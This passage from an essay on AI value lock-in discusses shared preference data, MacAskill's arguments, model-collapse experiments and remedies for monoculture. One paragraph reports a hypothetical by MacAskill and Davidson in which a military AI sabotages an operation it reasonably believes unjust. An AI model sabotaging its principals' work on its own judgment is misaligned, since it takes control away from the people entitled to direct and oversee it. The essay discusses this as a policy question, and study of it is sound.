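The paper also reports a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The starting opinions came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group began in two camps, and after 200 rounds nearly everyone was close to one extreme. Opinions on the other three topics also ended near an extreme. But the simulated people received no new evidence, and their instructions set how much they trusted the authority. Since one model played every part, the result may reflect how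 that model summarises a debate more than how people change their minds.

The evidence about real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in users' messages from about 840,000 WildChat conversations. Over a year, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

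Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops happened. Messages to a chatbot show which subjects people bring to it, not what they believe about those subjects. If a new version were better at some tasks, people might bring different subjects to it without changing their opinions. The loop could plausibly make a mistake last longer, but there is only weak evidence that it has started to.

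### MacAskill's case for keeping values open

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case against locking in values early in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, 2022). If some values are going to be locked in, he wants them to be open-minded and "morally exploratory", but he thinks removing the risk of lock-in would be better still (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023).

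One of his arguments, made on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. People tend to approve of whatever values they grew up with, so the fact that today's values seem right is weak evidence that they are. The $p$ in the formula is therefore probably larger than it feels.

Another concerns $T$. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a temporary advantage could become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another 20, and use those 20 years to gain another 40. In the past, rulers died and their successors thought differently. With sufficiently advanced AI, a state could give a system the goal of enforcing its constitution, store copies of the system, and use the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

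He also points out that values can persist even when the people in charge could change them, because those people never want to. This applies to ordinary companies as well as dictators. Six developers whose models all put safety first might be able to retrain them within months but never do it, because their annotators and customers approve of the current behavior and the models they use as judges give it high scores.

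Crooked Timber identifies three contentious claims behind MacAskill's argument: that society is fairly malleable now, that people can shape its future values, and that historically, early malleability tends to be followed by rigidity. The economist Robin Hanson also disagrees with MacAskill about lock-in, but his Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* endorses MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions.

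A shared preference dataset is also a long way from a constitution that an AI system enforces forever. Very powerful people would have to establish such a constitution deliberately, whereas a value monoculture could arise without anyone intending it. The main connection between the two is that those people may ask AI models for advice. MacAskill's argument gives a reason to take large values of $T$ seriously, but it doesn't show that a particular shared dataset would produce a large $T$.

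### What agreement buys

Some harms require only one permissive model. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a member of a doomsday cult who is ordering DNA samples and laboratory equipment to make a bioweapon. Suppose he also asks chatbots for help. If five developers' models refuse and the sixth agrees, he will use the sixth. If six developers write their rules independently, and each has a 5% chance of leaving a gap he can use, the chance that at least one leaves such a gap is $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26%. If they all adopt one set of rules with the same 5% chance of a gap, the chance is 5%. Their experts could also check one set of rules more thoroughly than each team could check its own.

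A common standard would also protect developers that want to be careful. MacAskill and Davidson expect competition to push companies towards models that refuse less, and perhaps flatter more. In one of their scenarios, a military AI sabotages an operation that it reasonably believes to be unjust. The government stops using it and switches to a competitor's model that follows instructions. The careful developer has lost its influence, and the next unjust operation will go ahead. In a second version, the developer has trained its model to follow clear rules about military use, and the model helps with the operation. Both political parties helped write those rules, and outsiders have tested them. If every company had to follow such rules, none could win customers by dropping them.

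Safety work also takes less effort when developers' standards converge. Every developer that forbids its models from encouraging frail people to take dangerous risks can use the same test for this fault and the same training method to fix it. If six companies define encouragement in six different ways, each needs its own test, and an outside auditor has to learn all six definitions.

Governments may have even more to gain from a shared constitution. MacAskill and Davidson describe two countries, one six months ahead of the other in AI. The country that is behind may threaten to attack data centres if it cannot tell whether its rival's AI would help overthrow its leaders. With a constitution that the two countries negotiated together and can verify that both their systems follow, each knows what the other's AI will refuse to do.

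Experimenting with values can also do lasting harm. A developer might train a model to tell unhappy users to cut off relatives who disapprove of them, then drop the idea after a year of complaints, but some of the families would never recover. The cost of testing, $C$, includes this damage, and for some values $C$ is large enough that early agreement is better, even if it would be hard to undo.

### Agreeing on prohibitions and little else

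The formula can give different answers for different values, so developers can agree on some and differ on others. They have good reason to agree early on prohibitions such as the one on helping with bioweapons, because nobody can undo the result of wrongly allowing that help, whereas wrongly forbidding a chemistry question inconveniences a student only until somebody changes the rule. Bad advice to the daughter could be very serious for her family, but it wouldn't endanger everyone else, and developers could learn a good deal by comparing different approaches to such cases.

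OpenAI already controls its models in layers. According to Newsroom America, the company sets the boundaries, other businesses direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both. Several developers could share the outermost boundaries and still write the rest of their principles separately. MacAskill and Davidson would probably welcome this, since they think the best world involves AI systems with many different characters.

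A shared minimum might not stay minimal. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill warns that if the whole world committed to a few basic moral norms, these could lead to much more thorough lock-in over time. Prohibitions also need interpretation. Developers might agree that a model must never help a son frighten his father out of his house, but disagree about whether describing a broken hip in detail counts as frightening him. If they all use one judge model to decide, they will also share its judgments on everything else it scores. They could avoid much of this overlap by sharing the written rule and a set of test cases while using their own judges and training answers. A fixed date for reviewing each rule would also help keep $T$ short.

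Very few people would have a say in such an agreement. In a conversation with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that even in the leading companies only a few people have primary responsibility for a model's personality. He and Davidson suggest finding out in advance what a broad coalition of people with "hard power" would accept. That might well prevent conflict between governments, but it would leave out people like the father, whose agreement would be better evidence that a rule is right.

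### How much variety is enough

Maintaining more alternatives takes more resources, and beyond some point it may not help. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) looked for that point in the other feedback loop, where models train on text that models wrote. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among one, two, four or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its share. The models then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided among the models again for training. They repeated this process for ten rounds and measured after each round how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

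The single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but it soon got much worse. The 16 models started badly, since each had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Four models did best on average over ten rounds. When Hodel and West repeated the experiment with a larger model, the best number of models over ten rounds rose to 16, the most they tried. Replacing a tenth of the model-written text with real text in each round improved the results but hardly changed the best number of models.

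The best amount of variety therefore depended on how many times the models recycled their own text, much as the value of testing depends on how long a mistake would last. Dividing the text also gave each model less of it, which helps once the text has become bad. Hodel and West think this explains part of the benefit, and the rest comes from models learning things from one another's text that they couldn't learn from their own. The models were tiny by current standards and started out identical. Predicting Wikipedia also has a correct answer, which advice about a father may not have, so the experiment can't show how many approaches to values the world needs.

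### What each remedy would change

Using independent annotators changes who judges the answers, but small teams would struggle to pay for them. At the prices Lambert gives, 60,000 judgments would cost at least $60,000 from people and less than $600 from a model. On questions about values, the money could also be wasted if the candidate answers are too alike to reveal people's differences, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found. For example, when a user says she is struggling with a loss, some annotators might prefer an answer that draws on faith, but they can't choose one if every candidate is secular.

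Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that even with answers from 21 models, none of the four standard methods they tried could reliably teach a model the values that those answers tended to leave out. Making the models' word choice more random didn't reliably help either. Their own method, which asks one model for deliberately diverse answers, worked much better. It also raised the share of answer sets with at least one answer that stressed economic or physical security from 30% to 53%.

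The dataset they built this way, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so a developer can see where opinion is divided. In 44% of cases, the annotators also explained their choice in their own words. In the father's case, a developer could learn that six people in ten chose his safety, and that two of those six were thinking mainly of his daughter.

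If every developer adopted this dataset, it would become another shared source. Their models would all learn from the same prompts and from annotators in the same five countries, and the range of values in the answers would depend on the model that generated them. But developers can share the method without sharing the data. Each could use a different model to generate diverse answers to its own prompts, and hire its own annotators.

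Other remedies change the prompts or the records. Li and colleagues propose drawing examples from root sources instead of the collections built on them. This widens the range of questions, but the same teacher model could still write all the answers. Recording a dataset's ancestry makes agreement between models more informative, provided the records name the judges and teachers as well as the earlier datasets, though it doesn't change any model's values.

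A developer could guard against one judge's consistent bias by using a panel of judges built on different base models. But if every developer used the same panel, their models would all be trained toward the same average judgment. To keep their models distinct, developers would need different panels, and somebody would have to study the cases on which the panels disagreed.

Published principles let people choose between developers and check whether models behave as intended. OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing principles also makes them easier to copy. OpenAI released an earlier version of the Spec under a licence that lets anyone reuse it freely, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*.

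Principles can also be too general to show where developers differ. Honesty, care and human agency are compatible with both answers about the father. Mowshowitz complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Each developer could instead publish what its model should tell the daughter and why, and do the same for a few hundred other cases on which decent people disagree. Families could then look for a different second opinion, and researchers could ask them a year later how it turned out.
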